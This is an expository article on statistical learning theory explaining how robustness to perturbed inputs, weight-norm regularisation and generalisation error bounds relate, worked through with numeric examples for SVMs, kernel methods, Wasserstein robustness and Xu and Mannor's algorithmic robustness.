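# Robustness, regularisation and generalisation in machine learning: what the error bounds guarantee

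## What an error guarantee can promise

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to do about as well on new data as on its training data. Robustness is its ability to keep the same answer, or nearly the same, when the data change a little, such as when a camera adds noise or a spam sender rewords a message. Regularisation is a training technique that either adds a penalty on the size of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to the error that training minimises, or caps their size outright.

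Researchers had known in a general way that robustness, regularisation and generalisation were related. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, penalising the weights is exactly equivalent to preparing for a worst-case disturbance of the training data. Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Robustness and generalization*, then used a kind of robustness to derive limits on a model's error on new data. Later theorems apply to deep neural networks. However, the theorems concern robustness to different changes and bound different errors, so it is easy to mistake a limit on one error for a limit on another.

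### Training loss, expected loss and the meaning of δ

A loss function turns a prediction and the right answer into a number, larger for worse predictions. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training loss is the average loss over the n examples in the training set. Expected loss is the average over new examples from the distribution that produced the training set. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) point out in *Stability and Generalization* that nobody can compute expected loss, because the distribution is unknown. A theorem can, however, bound the generalisation gap, which is expected loss minus training loss.

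A limit on the gap between training and test error gives a useful limit on test error only when the training loss is also low. If half the pictures show dogs, a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture has a gap near zero, because it is wrong about half the time both in training and on new pictures.

Most bounds on the gap hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", where the probability is over the random draw of the training set. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates this with papayas. On an island where 70% of papayas are tasty, a visitor may happen to taste only bad ones and conclude that all papayas are bad. With three papayas, the chance of this is 0.3³, or 2.7%; with ten, it is about six in a million. δ allows for this kind of unlucky sample. A bound with δ = 0.05 holds for at least 95% of random draws of the training set, which does not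 mean that 95% of predictions are right. For the remaining draws, it gives no limit on the gap.

The same textbook has a result that covers both kinds of failure. Suppose that a learner chooses among N rules, that one of them never errs, and that the learner picks any rule with no training errors. Then ln(N/δ)/ε examples are enough for the chosen rule to have an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 rules, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, 231 examples are enough. In this case, increasing confidence takes far fewer extra examples than increasing accuracy, since cutting δ to 0.1% adds 46 examples while halving ε doubles the total.

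### Four errors with similar names

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, begin from the complaint that the field has no agreed definition of adversarial risk. Four quantities need keeping apart:

- Worst-case training loss is the training loss after an adversary has moved the training inputs within a stated limit. The limit may apply to each input separately or, as Xu and colleagues prefer, to the total movement across the training set.
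- Expected loss involves new examples and no adversary.
- Robust risk is the expected loss on new examples when an adversary may move each one within a stated radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, use its complement, robust accuracy: the probability that the model classifies a new example correctly and keeps the same answer throughout the radius.
- The worst expected loss over a set of distributions allows the whole source of the data to change, within some set that the analyst specifies.

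Robust risk is never below expected loss, and worst-case training loss is never below training loss, because an adversary can always leave a point where it is. There is no such ordering between the training set and new data, as three toy classifiers on the number line show. All use the 0–1 loss, and the adversary's radius is 0.2. For the last column, the set contains every distribution that can be made by moving the inputs an average distance of at most 0.2, with the labels unchanged.

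| Classifier | Worst-case training loss | Expected loss | Robust risk | Worst expected loss over the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 0 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Narrow gap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the memoriser example, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and every label is +1. The classifier is trained on two points, at 2 and 8, and answers +1 within 0.5 of either and −1 everywhere else. It is robust on the training set, because moving either point by 0.2 leaves its answer correct, but it is wrong on 80% of new inputs.

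The narrow-gap data sit at +0.1 with label +1 and at −0.1 with label −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of the input. It makes no errors on unperturbed data, but a shift of 0.2 can move any input across zero, so its robust risk at that radius is 1. Pydi and Jog note that under this definition even the best possible classifier can have positive robust risk, and that the risk can be zero only if the two classes are at least twice the radius apart. With a radius of 0.2, the classes here would need to be at least 0.4 apart, but they are only 0.2 apart.

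The wide-gap data are at +1 and −1. Moving an input by 0.2 never causes an error, so the robust risk is zero. But if the 0.2 limit applies only to the average move, an adversary can leave four-fifths of the inputs alone and use the whole allowance to push the remaining fifth just past zero.

The last two columns, robust risk and worst expected loss, are equal under some technical conditions if the set contains only distributions reachable without moving any input further than the radius. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives this equivalence as a theorem, and Pydi and Jog work out when it holds. For a limit μ on the average movement, *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves a looser result, that the probability of error under the shifted distribution is at most the robust risk at radius R plus μ/R. The μ/R term covers inputs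 that move further than R, which can be at most a fraction μ/R of them if the average movement is μ. The analyst can choose R. For the wide-gap data with μ = 0.2, R = 0.2 gives a useless bound of 1, while R just under 1 gives a bound just above 0.2, which is about the true value.

Some researchers are concerned with a still larger quantity, the highest loss anywhere in the input space. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats robust risk as a practical proxy for it, and notes that robust risk can underestimate that loss but not overestimate it.

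### Three kinds of insensitivity

A theorem can use a model's error on training data to bound its error on new data only if there is some reason why a small change should have a small effect. The trained model's output may change little when an input changes slightly. The algorithm may return nearly the same model when one training example changes. Or a penalty may keep the weights small, which helps with both.

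The first case is moved inputs, and the example is a linear classifier with two inputs and weights w = (1.2, 1.6). Its score is 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂, and it predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. A norm measures the length of a vector, and the ordinary Euclidean norm of w is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2. The input x = (0.25, 0.75) has a score of 1.5. If its label is +1, its score margin, the amount by which the correct class leads, is also 1.5.

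Moving the input by a vector v changes the score by w·v. The largest value of w·v over all v of length at most 1 is the dual norm of w. For Euclidean length, the dual norm is the Euclidean norm, here 2, so each unit of movement changes the score by at most 2. The input must therefore move at least 1.5/2 = 0.75 to reach the boundary, where the score is zero.

A guarantee of robustness within some radius means little unless the norm is known, because the distance depends on how the move is measured. If the adversary may shift every coordinate by up to r, the relevant dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, here 2.8, and the distance drops to about 0.54. The difference is much larger in high dimensions. A classifier with 1,000 equal weights and the same Euclidean norm of 2 has absolute weights that sum to about 63, so a shift of 0.024 in every coordinate is enough to use up a margin of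 1.5.

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), where y is the label, +1 or −1. The loss is zero when y × score is at least 1, and it is at least 1 for a wrong answer, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. The score has Lipschitz constant 2, and the hinge loss changes by at most 1 for each unit of score, so moving any input by 0.2 changes its hinge loss by at most 0.4. The loss on the input x stays at zero under such a move, because its score cannot fall below 1.1. For an input with label +1 and a score of 0.8, the loss could rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

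The calculation of the 0.75 did not use the label of x. If the label had been −1, the prediction would have been wrong, with a hinge loss of 2.5, and it would have stayed wrong for every move shorter than 0.75. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate of robustness shows that a prediction is stable, and that a stable prediction may be confidently wrong.

Insensitivity to changes in the training set is different from insensitivity to changes in an input. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm uniformly stable if removing or replacing one training example always changes the loss at any point by only a small amount. An algorithm that predicts the more common training label for every input is unaffected by moving an input. Yet if the training labels split 51 to 50, replacing one example can flip every prediction. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same very steep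 classifier is perfectly stable, but that classifier can be arbitrarily sensitive to a moved input. Xu and Mannor also distinguish stability from their own notion of robustness. Statisticians use "robustness" in another sense, to mean insensitivity to slight contamination of the data's distribution.

The weight norm of a linear classifier is the Lipschitz constant of its score, so small weights limit how fast the score can change. In Xu and Mannor's regression version, if the weight norm is at most c and two examples lie within ε of each other in both input and target, their absolute errors differ by at most (c + 1)ε. A penalty on the squared norm also makes the algorithm stable. The lecture notes *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* state this result for losses such as the hinge loss.

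However, shrinking the weights does not by itself move the boundary away from the data. Halving the weights above to (0.6, 0.8) lowers the norm to 1, but it also lowers the score of x to 0.75, so the distance stays at 0.75. The hinge loss at x rises from zero to 0.25. Distance depends on the margin relative to the norm, so a penalty helps only if training keeps the margins up while the weights shrink.

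### From one layer to many

A neural network alternates matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions called activations. For a matrix, the counterpart of the weight norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector in Euclidean length. Write a layer as φ(Wx + b), with W the weight matrix, b a fixed shift and φ an activation whose Lipschitz constant is 1, and write ‖W‖ for the spectral norm. Two lines then bound the Lipschitz constant of a network f with L layers:

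‖φ(Wx + b) − φ(Wx′ + b)‖ ≤ ‖W(x − x′)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖ for each layer;

Applying the first line to each layer, from the last back to the first, gives ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ · ‖W_(L−1)‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖ · ‖x − x′‖.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which helped make adversarial examples famous, computed such layer-by-layer limits for an image classifier and suggested penalising them. The product of these limits takes little computation, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks but says it can be far too pessimistic.

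Multiplying the layers' spectral norms can overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has spectral norm 3, so the product of the norms is 9. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the two layers together multiply each positive coordinate by 1.5, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.5. The product is too large because it multiplies the largest stretch of each layer, even though the second layer shrinks the direction that the first stretches most.

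The condition on activations also needs checking. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), lists constants of 1 for ReLU and tanh but about 1.13 for GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU. Twelve GELU layers multiply the bound by a little over 4. Standard self-attention, the central operation in large language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant when input size is unlimited, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. For such models, the product rule gives no finite bound unless one restricts the inputs or alters the attention layer.

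### When a bound is vacuous

Some bounds on the gap, including Xu and Mannor's, depend on how many small regions the space of possible examples contains. Xu and Mannor's bound compares each new example with training examples in the same region. The usual count is the covering number, the fewest balls of a given radius that cover a set. With a radius of 0.05, the line from 0 to 1 needs 10 balls. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, the unit square needs 100 and the unit cube 1,000. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels have 784 coordinates, so the space of such images needs 10⁷⁸⁴. Any training set leaves almost all of those regions empty, and a bound that needs more examples than regions to be small is enormous.

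A bound is vacuous when it is at least as large as the largest value the loss can take. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a correct proof that it is at most 40 excludes nothing. The threshold depends on the loss. For the linear classifier with weight norm 2 and inputs of length at most 1, the hinge loss can reach 3, so a bound of 2 on the expected hinge loss is not vacuous, though it still allows any error rate from 0 to 1.

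Bounds can be vacuous for reasons other than high dimension. The classical bound for uniformly stable algorithms, as *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) states it for losses between 0 and 1, limits the gap to a constant times (γ + 1/n)√(n ln(1/δ)), where γ is the most that changing one of the n training examples can alter the loss. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring the constant, the formula gives about 0.04 if γ = 1/n. If γ = 1/√n, so that changing one example alters the loss by at most 0.01, it gives about 2.2, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1.

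## Support vector machines: a weight penalty as insurance against moved data

The score of a support vector machine (SVM) is w·x + b, where the offset b lets the boundary lie away from the origin. Training minimises the total hinge loss on the n training examples plus a penalty on the size of w. The usual justification is that the penalty limits how complicated the classifier can be. Xu and colleagues showed that, on most data that no flat boundary classifies perfectly, the penalty is also exactly the extra training loss that an adversary could cause by moving the inputs within a fixed total distance.

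### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies when the training data are non-separable, meaning that every choice of w and b leaves at least one training example on the boundary or on its wrong side. Write vᵢ for the shift of input xᵢ, and let c be the most that the lengths of all the shifts may add up to. Then these two problems are equivalent:

- choose w and b to minimise the largest value of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + vᵢ) + b)) over all shifts with ‖v₁‖* + … + ‖vₙ‖* ≤ c;
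- choose w and b to minimise c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The star marks the dual norm, so the choice of penalty determines which norm measures the shifts. Most SVM software penalises the squared norm instead, but both terms are convex, so a suitable change of c makes the two problems equivalent.

The proof fixes w and b and shows that the worst-case loss equals the penalised loss by bounding it from above and below. The upper bound holds because moving xᵢ by vᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖ · ‖vᵢ‖*, and the total movement over the training set is at most c. The total loss therefore rises by at most c‖w‖.

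The lower limit holds because the data are non-separable, so some example has a score margin of zero or less. Its hinge loss is at least 1, and any further fall in its margin raises the loss by the same amount. If an adversary uses the whole budget to move that example in the direction that lowers its margin fastest, the loss rises by exactly c‖w‖. Since the two limits agree for every w and b, the two problems have the same minimisers.

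Suppose the three training examples on the number line are (2, +1), (−0.5, −1) and (−0.5, +1), with w = 1 and b = 0. No classifier can get all three right, because the same input appears with both labels. The score margins are 2, 0.5 and −0.5, so the hinge losses are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and the total is 2.0. With a total budget of 0.3, the adversary can move the third input from −0.5 to −0.8, which raises its loss to 1.8 and the total to 2.3. This matches the theorem, since 2.3 is the training loss plus 0.3 × ‖w‖. Using the whole budget on the second example would raise the total by the same amount. Using it on the first would not raise the total, because a margin of 1.7 still has zero hinge loss.

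### A total budget and separate budgets

If the adversary can instead move each of the three inputs by 0.3, the second and third losses both rise by 0.3 and the total becomes 2.6. In general, a separate budget of c for each input makes the worst-case loss Σ max(0, 1 + c‖w‖ − marginᵢ), where marginᵢ is the score margin of example i. The loss on every example with a margin of 1 or less rises by c‖w‖. If all n examples have margins of 1 or less, the total loss rises by nc‖w‖, which is n times the penalty for a total budget of c.

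Before Xu and colleagues, researchers had mostly set a separate limit on how far each example could move. In their preprint, Xu and colleagues object that the smallest set of disturbances of this kind that contains theirs allows a total movement of nc, and so can lead to a penalty coefficient as large as nc. In the published version, they omit this calculation but still call separate limits overly conservative because they let many examples undergo their worst disturbance at once.

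The comparison depends on holding c fixed. If noise moves every input by 0.3, the total movement in the three-point example is 0.9. Allowing any total movement of 0.9 gives a worst-case loss of 2.9, higher than the 2.6 for separate budgets. A total budget is less conservative when a few inputs may move far and the rest hardly move. Separate budgets also suit cases where many adversaries act independently, such as spam senders who each reword their own message. Researchers who train neural networks against adversarial inputs generally use separate budgets.

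If software minimises the average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖, the penalty protects the SVM against input shifts that total nλ, or an average of λ per input. With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.001, one input can move by 10, or all of them can move by 0.001.

Because the worst case needs only one moved example, the theorem also holds for other sets of shifts. The adversary may be allowed to move only one input, or may face a limit on the sum of √(c‖vᵢ‖*). The penalty is still c‖w‖ as long as any single input can be moved by the full c and the sizes of the shifts never add up to more than c.

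### Matching the penalty to the disturbance

If a norm penalty protects against a particular disturbance, the designer can start from the disturbance and derive the penalty. The published version by Xu and colleagues gives the example of photographs taken under varying background light. A change of light alters every pixel's value a lot, but by nearly the same amount. The set of possible shifts therefore has a large limit c₁ on overall length and a much smaller limit c₂ on how far the pixels may depart from their common change. The penalty is the largest value of w·v for any shift v in that set.

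With two pixels, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.1, the weights (1, 1) carry a penalty of about 1.41 and the weights (1, −1) a penalty of about 0.14. An ordinary SVM would penalise them equally because they have the same Euclidean norm. But the first pair responds to overall brightness, which the lighting changes a great deal, while the second responds only to the contrast between the pixels. Xu and colleagues show that standard convex optimisation software can still solve the resulting training problem efficiently.

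An analyst who can simulate the noise can also set c to the 95th percentile of the total movement. The penalised loss is then at least as large as the loss on the noisy data with 95% probability. An analyst who instead has a prior distribution over the total movement can set c to the expected movement, because averaging c‖w‖ over the prior gives the expected movement times ‖w‖. The preprint suggests a third method, which needs no knowledge of the noise, of splitting the training set in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measuring how far apart they are. All three methods replace the usual practice of trying several penalties and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data, but they are only as good as the analyst's model of the disturbance.

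### What changes when the data are separable

The upper limit in the proof holds for any data. The lower limit can fail if a flat boundary separates the two classes, because every example may then have a margin well above 1. Take the examples (2, +1) and (−2, −1), with b = 0 and a total budget of 0.3. At w = 1 both margins are 2. The adversary can reduce one of them to 1.7, which causes no hinge loss, so the worst-case loss is zero while the penalised loss is 0.3.

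The two problems also have different solutions here. The worst-case loss is zero for every w of at least 1/1.7, or about 0.59. The penalised loss is lowest at w = 0.5, where it is 0.15. Both margins are exactly 1 at that point, so a shift of 0.3 adds 0.15 to the loss, and the penalised loss equals the worst-case loss for this classifier.

The same is true of any classifier that minimises the penalised loss. If all its margins were above 1, shrinking w and b slightly would lower the penalty without creating any hinge loss, so it would not be a minimiser. It must have an example with a margin of at most 1, which is enough for the lower half of the proof. On separable data, the SVM's objective therefore still exactly equals its worst-case training loss, but it no longer follows that the SVM has the lowest worst-case loss of all linear classifiers.

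### Shifts in feature space

Many SVMs draw curved boundaries by mapping each input x to a vector Φ(x) in a feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions, and drawing a flat boundary there. The computation needs only the kernel k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), which measures the similarity between two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, here exp(−‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows.

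Xu and colleagues extend the theorem to this setting, where w is a vector in feature space and the adversary moves Φ(xᵢ) instead of xᵢ. The theorem still assumes non-separable data, but with a Gaussian kernel the data are always separable in feature space unless the same input appears with both labels. For this kernel, the penalised loss is therefore in general only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

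Engineers care about changes to the input, so we need to convert input shifts into feature shifts. The squared distance between two feature vectors is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′), which for the Gaussian kernel is 2 − 2exp(−‖x − x′‖²). An input shift of 0.1 moves the feature vector by about 0.14, a shift of 0.5 moves it by about 0.67, and no shift moves it by more than √2, about 1.41. A classifier that tolerates every feature shift up to 0.67 therefore tolerates every input shift up to 0.5. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for any kernel under which nearby inputs have nearby feature vectors, a condition that every continuous kernel meets on a bounded set of inputs.

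The paper's example of a kernel that fails the condition equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Any two different inputs are then √2 apart in feature space, even if they differ by a millionth, so a feature-space budget below √2 gives no protection against any movement of the input. The trained SVM can fit its training examples arbitrarily closely, but on every other input the kernel terms are zero and the prediction is the sign of b. With two equally common classes and inputs that never repeat, it is wrong half the time on new data, however many training examples it has. It is another form of the memoriser from the earlier table, and the theorem about feature-space shifts applies fully to it.

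### A claimed equality that fails

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues claim a tighter link for kernels of the form f(‖x − x′‖) with f decreasing. According to their Theorem 14, the highest score an adversary can reach by moving the input by up to a distance c equals the highest score reachable by moving the input's feature vector by up to √(2f(0) − 2f(c)).

The case w = Φ(x) with a Gaussian kernel refutes this. The score at x is k(x, x) = 1, and it is below 1 at any other input, so no input shift can raise it. With c = 0.5, the permitted feature shift is 0.67, and a shift of that size in the direction of w raises the score to 1.67. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013) published this counterexample in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, in the same journal as the theorem. The theorem is the same in the preprint and the published version, so review did not remove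 the error.

The mistake is to assume that the feature vectors of single inputs come arbitrarily close to every point in feature space. With a Gaussian kernel, these vectors all have length 1, so none comes near a vector of length 1.67. The input adversary can still never do more than the feature adversary, so one direction of the claim holds. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi note that no other result in the paper relies on the theorem.

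The conversion is not guaranteed to be tight. Suppose that x has label +1 and the adversary wants to lower its score. With w = Φ(x), an input shift of 0.5 lowers the score from 1 to 0.78, a fall of 0.22, while the feature-space bound allows a fall of 0.67. For an input shift of 0.1, the true fall is 0.01 and the bound allows 0.14. The bound is exact for some other classifiers, such as w = Φ(x′) − Φ(x) when the input moves from x to x′. A kernel SVM's penalty therefore protects against moved inputs, but it may also protect against many disturbances that no input could produce.

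### Recent work on kernels and adversaries

In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) accept this extra protection because it makes the problem easy to solve. They study regression with squared loss and let the adversary move each example's feature vector by up to r. Finding the worst input shift for a nonlinear function is generally intractable, but the worst feature shift has a formula. For a prediction f(x) and target y, the worst squared error is (|y − f(x)| + r‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm of the function's weights in feature space. With an error of 0.5, a norm of 2 and r = 0.1, the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.49. The formula needs no separability condition, because squared loss has no flat region where a small shift would leave the loss unchanged.

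Kernel ridge regression, the standard method, adds a penalty λ‖f‖² to the average squared error. Expanding the adversarial formula gives a penalty of 2r‖f‖ times the average absolute error, plus r²‖f‖². This penalty grows with the errors, so it is larger when the data are noisy. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that r can therefore be set in proportion to 1/√n without knowing the noise level, whereas the best λ for ridge regression depends on that level. In their experiments, the default r often did about as well as ridge regression with a cross-validated λ.

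They also bound the average squared difference between the fitted function and the true one at the training inputs. The bound is the smaller of two expressions, one of which is 4(2σR/r + R²)(r + g)². Here σ is the size of the noise, R is the norm of the true function, and g is the most that a function of norm 1 can correlate with the noise, about 1/√n for a Gaussian kernel. With σ = R = 1, n = 10,000 and r = g = 0.01, the expression is about 0.32. Predicting zero everywhere would have an error of at most 1 in this case, so the bound is only a modest improvement. It doesn't cover new inputs or an adversary at test time.

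Anyone using the method for its robustness should check the conversion from r to input distance, because the Gaussian entry in Ribeiro and colleagues' table of input radii has r where the distance formula gives r². For r = 0.1 and the kernel above, the table gives a radius of about 0.23, but the correct radius is about 0.07. An input shift of 0.23 moves the feature vector by about 0.32, roughly three times the 0.1 that the training covered.

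*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes the bound of Xu and colleagues, on which earlier feature-space methods rely, as often over-conservative, and returns to limiting shifts in the input. The exact worst case is intractable, so the method minimises an upper bound on it, which is a convex problem for two classes. When the permitted shift is zero, the method reduces to ordinary kernel logistic regression. It guards against different disturbances than the feature-space methods do, but it still controls worst-case training loss.

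### From training examples to new ones

So far the adversary has only moved training inputs. To extend the argument to expected loss, Xu and colleagues treat new examples as moved copies of training examples. They draw n new examples from the same distribution as the n training examples and match each one, where possible, with an unused training example that has the same label and lies within a distance c. The fraction of new examples left unmatched is u.

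A matched example is its partner moved by at most c, so its hinge loss is at most the partner's hinge loss plus c‖w‖. Since the hinge loss is never below the 0–1 loss, this also limits the number of errors on matched examples. Counting every unmatched example as an error gives

error rate on the new examples ≤ u + c‖w‖ + average hinge loss on the training set.

With u = 0.1, c = 0.1, ‖w‖ = 2 and an average hinge loss of 0.05, the error rate is at most 0.35. Here c is a separate budget for each example. The argument uses only the upper bound from the original theorem, so it does not need non-separable data or an exact equivalence. According to a remark in the published version that is missing from the preprint, the same proof works for any method whose regularised loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

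To show that u becomes small, we divide the input space into cubes with sides of c/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates, and make a separate copy of each cube for each label. Two examples in the same cell are close enough to match. If there are T cells, the probability that u is at least λ is no more than exp(−nλ²/8 + (T + 1) ln 2). For any fixed c, this bound goes to zero as n grows, because T does not depend on n. A short further step extends the result from one random set of new examples to expected loss.

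The bound requires many training examples because the number of cells is large. The table gives the number of training examples at which the formula guarantees u < 0.1 with 99% probability, for inputs in a unit cube and c = 0.1.

| Input coordinates | Cells | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15,300 |
| 2 | 450 | 254,000 |
| 10 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 784 | about 7 × 10¹⁹¹⁸ | about 4 × 10¹⁹²¹ |

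The requirement falls if the data occupy only a few of the cells, because only those cells count. But the proof assumes only that the inputs are bounded, so an analyst would have to know separately that the distribution is concentrated in this way.

Xu and colleagues use the bound to prove that SVMs are consistent, meaning that with enough data their error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. The kernel must be rich enough to approximate every continuous function, and c must shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so that the penalty stops mattering. But c must shrink more slowly than u, because the SVM's weight norm can be as large as 1/c, and an unmatched example can therefore have a hinge loss of that order. Under their example schedule, c would not fall to 0.1 until there were about two billion examples, even with a single input coordinate between 0 and 1.

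The feature space of a kernel SVM may have infinitely many dimensions, so dividing it into cells could take infinitely many cells. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the input space, and use the conversion between input and feature shifts to show that two inputs in the same cell have nearby feature vectors. This step fails for the kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise, because the feature vectors of two different inputs stay far apart however close the inputs are.

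### Moving the whole distribution

The matching argument compares two samples, whereas *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) compares distributions directly. It treats the training set as a distribution with probability 1/n on each of the n examples. One distribution can be turned into another by moving probability, and each move is measured by the amount of probability times the distance it travels. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is the smallest possible total over all the moves. An adversary may choose any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training set, and the learner minimises the expected loss under the worst choice.

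If changing a label counts as an infinite distance, so that only inputs can move, this worst-case loss for an SVM is the average hinge loss plus ρ‖w‖. This is the same penalty as before, with nρ in place of c. If the distance is finite, the adversary can also change labels, which leads to other training problems. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show how to solve these for many common losses.

The equality with the norm penalty no longer needs non-separable data, because the adversary can move part of the probability at a point and leave the rest. Suppose the data are again the separable examples (2, +1) and (−2, −1), with w = 1 and ρ = 0.15, the average that corresponds to a total of 0.3. Moving whole examples by a total of 0.3 left the hinge loss at zero. But the adversary can now take 1% of the probability from x = 2 and move it 15 units to the left, which is an average move of 0.15.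 That 1% has a score of −13 and a hinge loss of 14, so the expected loss is 0.14. Moving 0.1% of the probability by 150 units gives 0.149. By moving smaller fractions further, the adversary can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0.15, which is ρ‖w‖.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues still need a separability condition to prove that their problem is equivalent to the older one with whole examples, but they can solve their own problem efficiently for any training set. The example also shows a drawback of dropping the condition. The worst case places a tiny amount of data at an enormous distance, which may be impossible if inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. With bounded inputs, the norm penalty can again exceed the true worst case.

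This formulation bounds the expected loss directly, since the expected loss is at most the worst-case loss if the true distribution lies within ρ of the training set. But ρ may have to be large. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a result by Fournier and Guillin that the distance between the training set and the true distribution shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)), so the guarantee still depends on dimension even though it doesn't use cells. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples give a distance of 0.01 with one input coordinate, 0.43 with ten and 0.99 with 784. With ten coordinates, halving the distance takes about 2,000 times as much data.

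### Whether robustness is why SVMs generalise

In the abstracts of both versions, Xu and colleagues say their consistency proof establishes robustness as "the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". The proof does show that robustness can be sufficient for good generalisation. To conclude that the expected loss is low, it needs three conditions: the classifier's loss changes slowly, the penalised training loss is low, and the training examples cover the input space densely enough.

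Calling robustness "the reason" is a stronger claim, and there are grounds to doubt it. Low expected loss does not require robustness to shifts of a given size, as the narrow-gap classifier showed. SVMs can also be proved consistent without the robustness argument, as Ingo Steinwart had done in 2005 using stability and measures of how many different classifiers the SVM can choose from. Xu and colleagues keep the first three steps of his proof and replace the fourth, which ties the penalised training loss to the expected loss.

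Their step is also far too weak to explain good results at realistic sample sizes. For small greyscale images with 784 pixels, it requires more examples than anyone could collect, so if an SVM does well on such images with a few thousand examples, something else must contribute. One candidate is the stability that a squared-norm penalty provides, since the bounds for stable algorithms do not include the number of cells.

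In favour of the claim, a designer can use the robustness view to identify a kernel that will fail and to adapt the penalty to a known disturbance. A general limit on complexity helps less with adapting the penalty.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain a second bound in which the excess over the training loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n whatever the dimension, but only by limiting the set of classifiers in advance. They also cite work by Blanchet and colleagues showing that a radius of order 1/√n is the best choice for large n, even though a ball of that size is too small to be relied on to contain the true distribution. The faster rate therefore depends on restricting the classifiers, which is the older explanation of why penalties work, and not only on insuring against every distribution that might be the true one. For a linear SVM the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because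 the same number, ‖w‖, measures both how sensitive the classifier is to a moved input and how large a set of classifiers the penalty leaves to choose from.

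## Large-margin classifiers: from similar loss on nearby points to a bound on expected loss

The guarantees for support vector machines use the norm of the weights, so they apply only to classifiers that are linear in some feature space. Xu and Mannor removed that restriction with a theorem that covers any learning algorithm whose loss on a new example is close to its loss on similar training examples. The simplest case is the large-margin classifier, whose training points all lie at least some distance from the decision boundary. In this section, margin means that distance, measured in input space.

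### Similar loss within a cell

An example is an input with its label. An algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if we can divide the space of all examples into K cells such that, for every training set, the trained model's loss on any new example differs by at most ε from its loss on each training example in the same cell. The cells must be the same for every training set, but ε may depend on the training set.

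Without that last condition, the definition would be useless. An analyst who could draw the cells after seeing the data could put the training examples in one cell and everything else in another. Any classifier with no training errors would then be robust with K = 2 and ε = 0, because the second cell contains no training example to compare with. For a classifier that memorised 10,000 training examples and was wrong on every new input, the theorem would limit the generalisation gap to about 0.03, when the true gap is 1.

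The definition of algorithmic robustness does not involve distance, so it differs from resistance to an adversary. For example, the algorithm from the first section that always returns the same steep classifier is (2, 0)-robust under the 0–1 loss, with one cell for the examples the classifier gets right and one for those it gets wrong. Algorithmic robustness has a geometric meaning only if we choose small regions of the input space as cells.

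### The proof and its two sources of error

Write pᵢ for the probability that a new example falls in cell i, qᵢ for the fraction of training examples in that cell, and mᵢ for the average loss on new examples there. The expected loss is Σ pᵢmᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢmᵢ splits the gap into two parts:

expected loss − training loss = (Σ qᵢmᵢ − training loss) + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)mᵢ.

The first part comes from variation of the loss within a cell. The loss on each training example differs by at most ε from the average loss on new examples in the same cell. The second part comes from misestimated cell probabilities, since the training set will contain too many examples from some cells and too few from others. If the loss never exceeds M, this part is at most M Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. A cell with no training examples has qᵢ = 0, so it adds its whole probability pᵢ to the sum.

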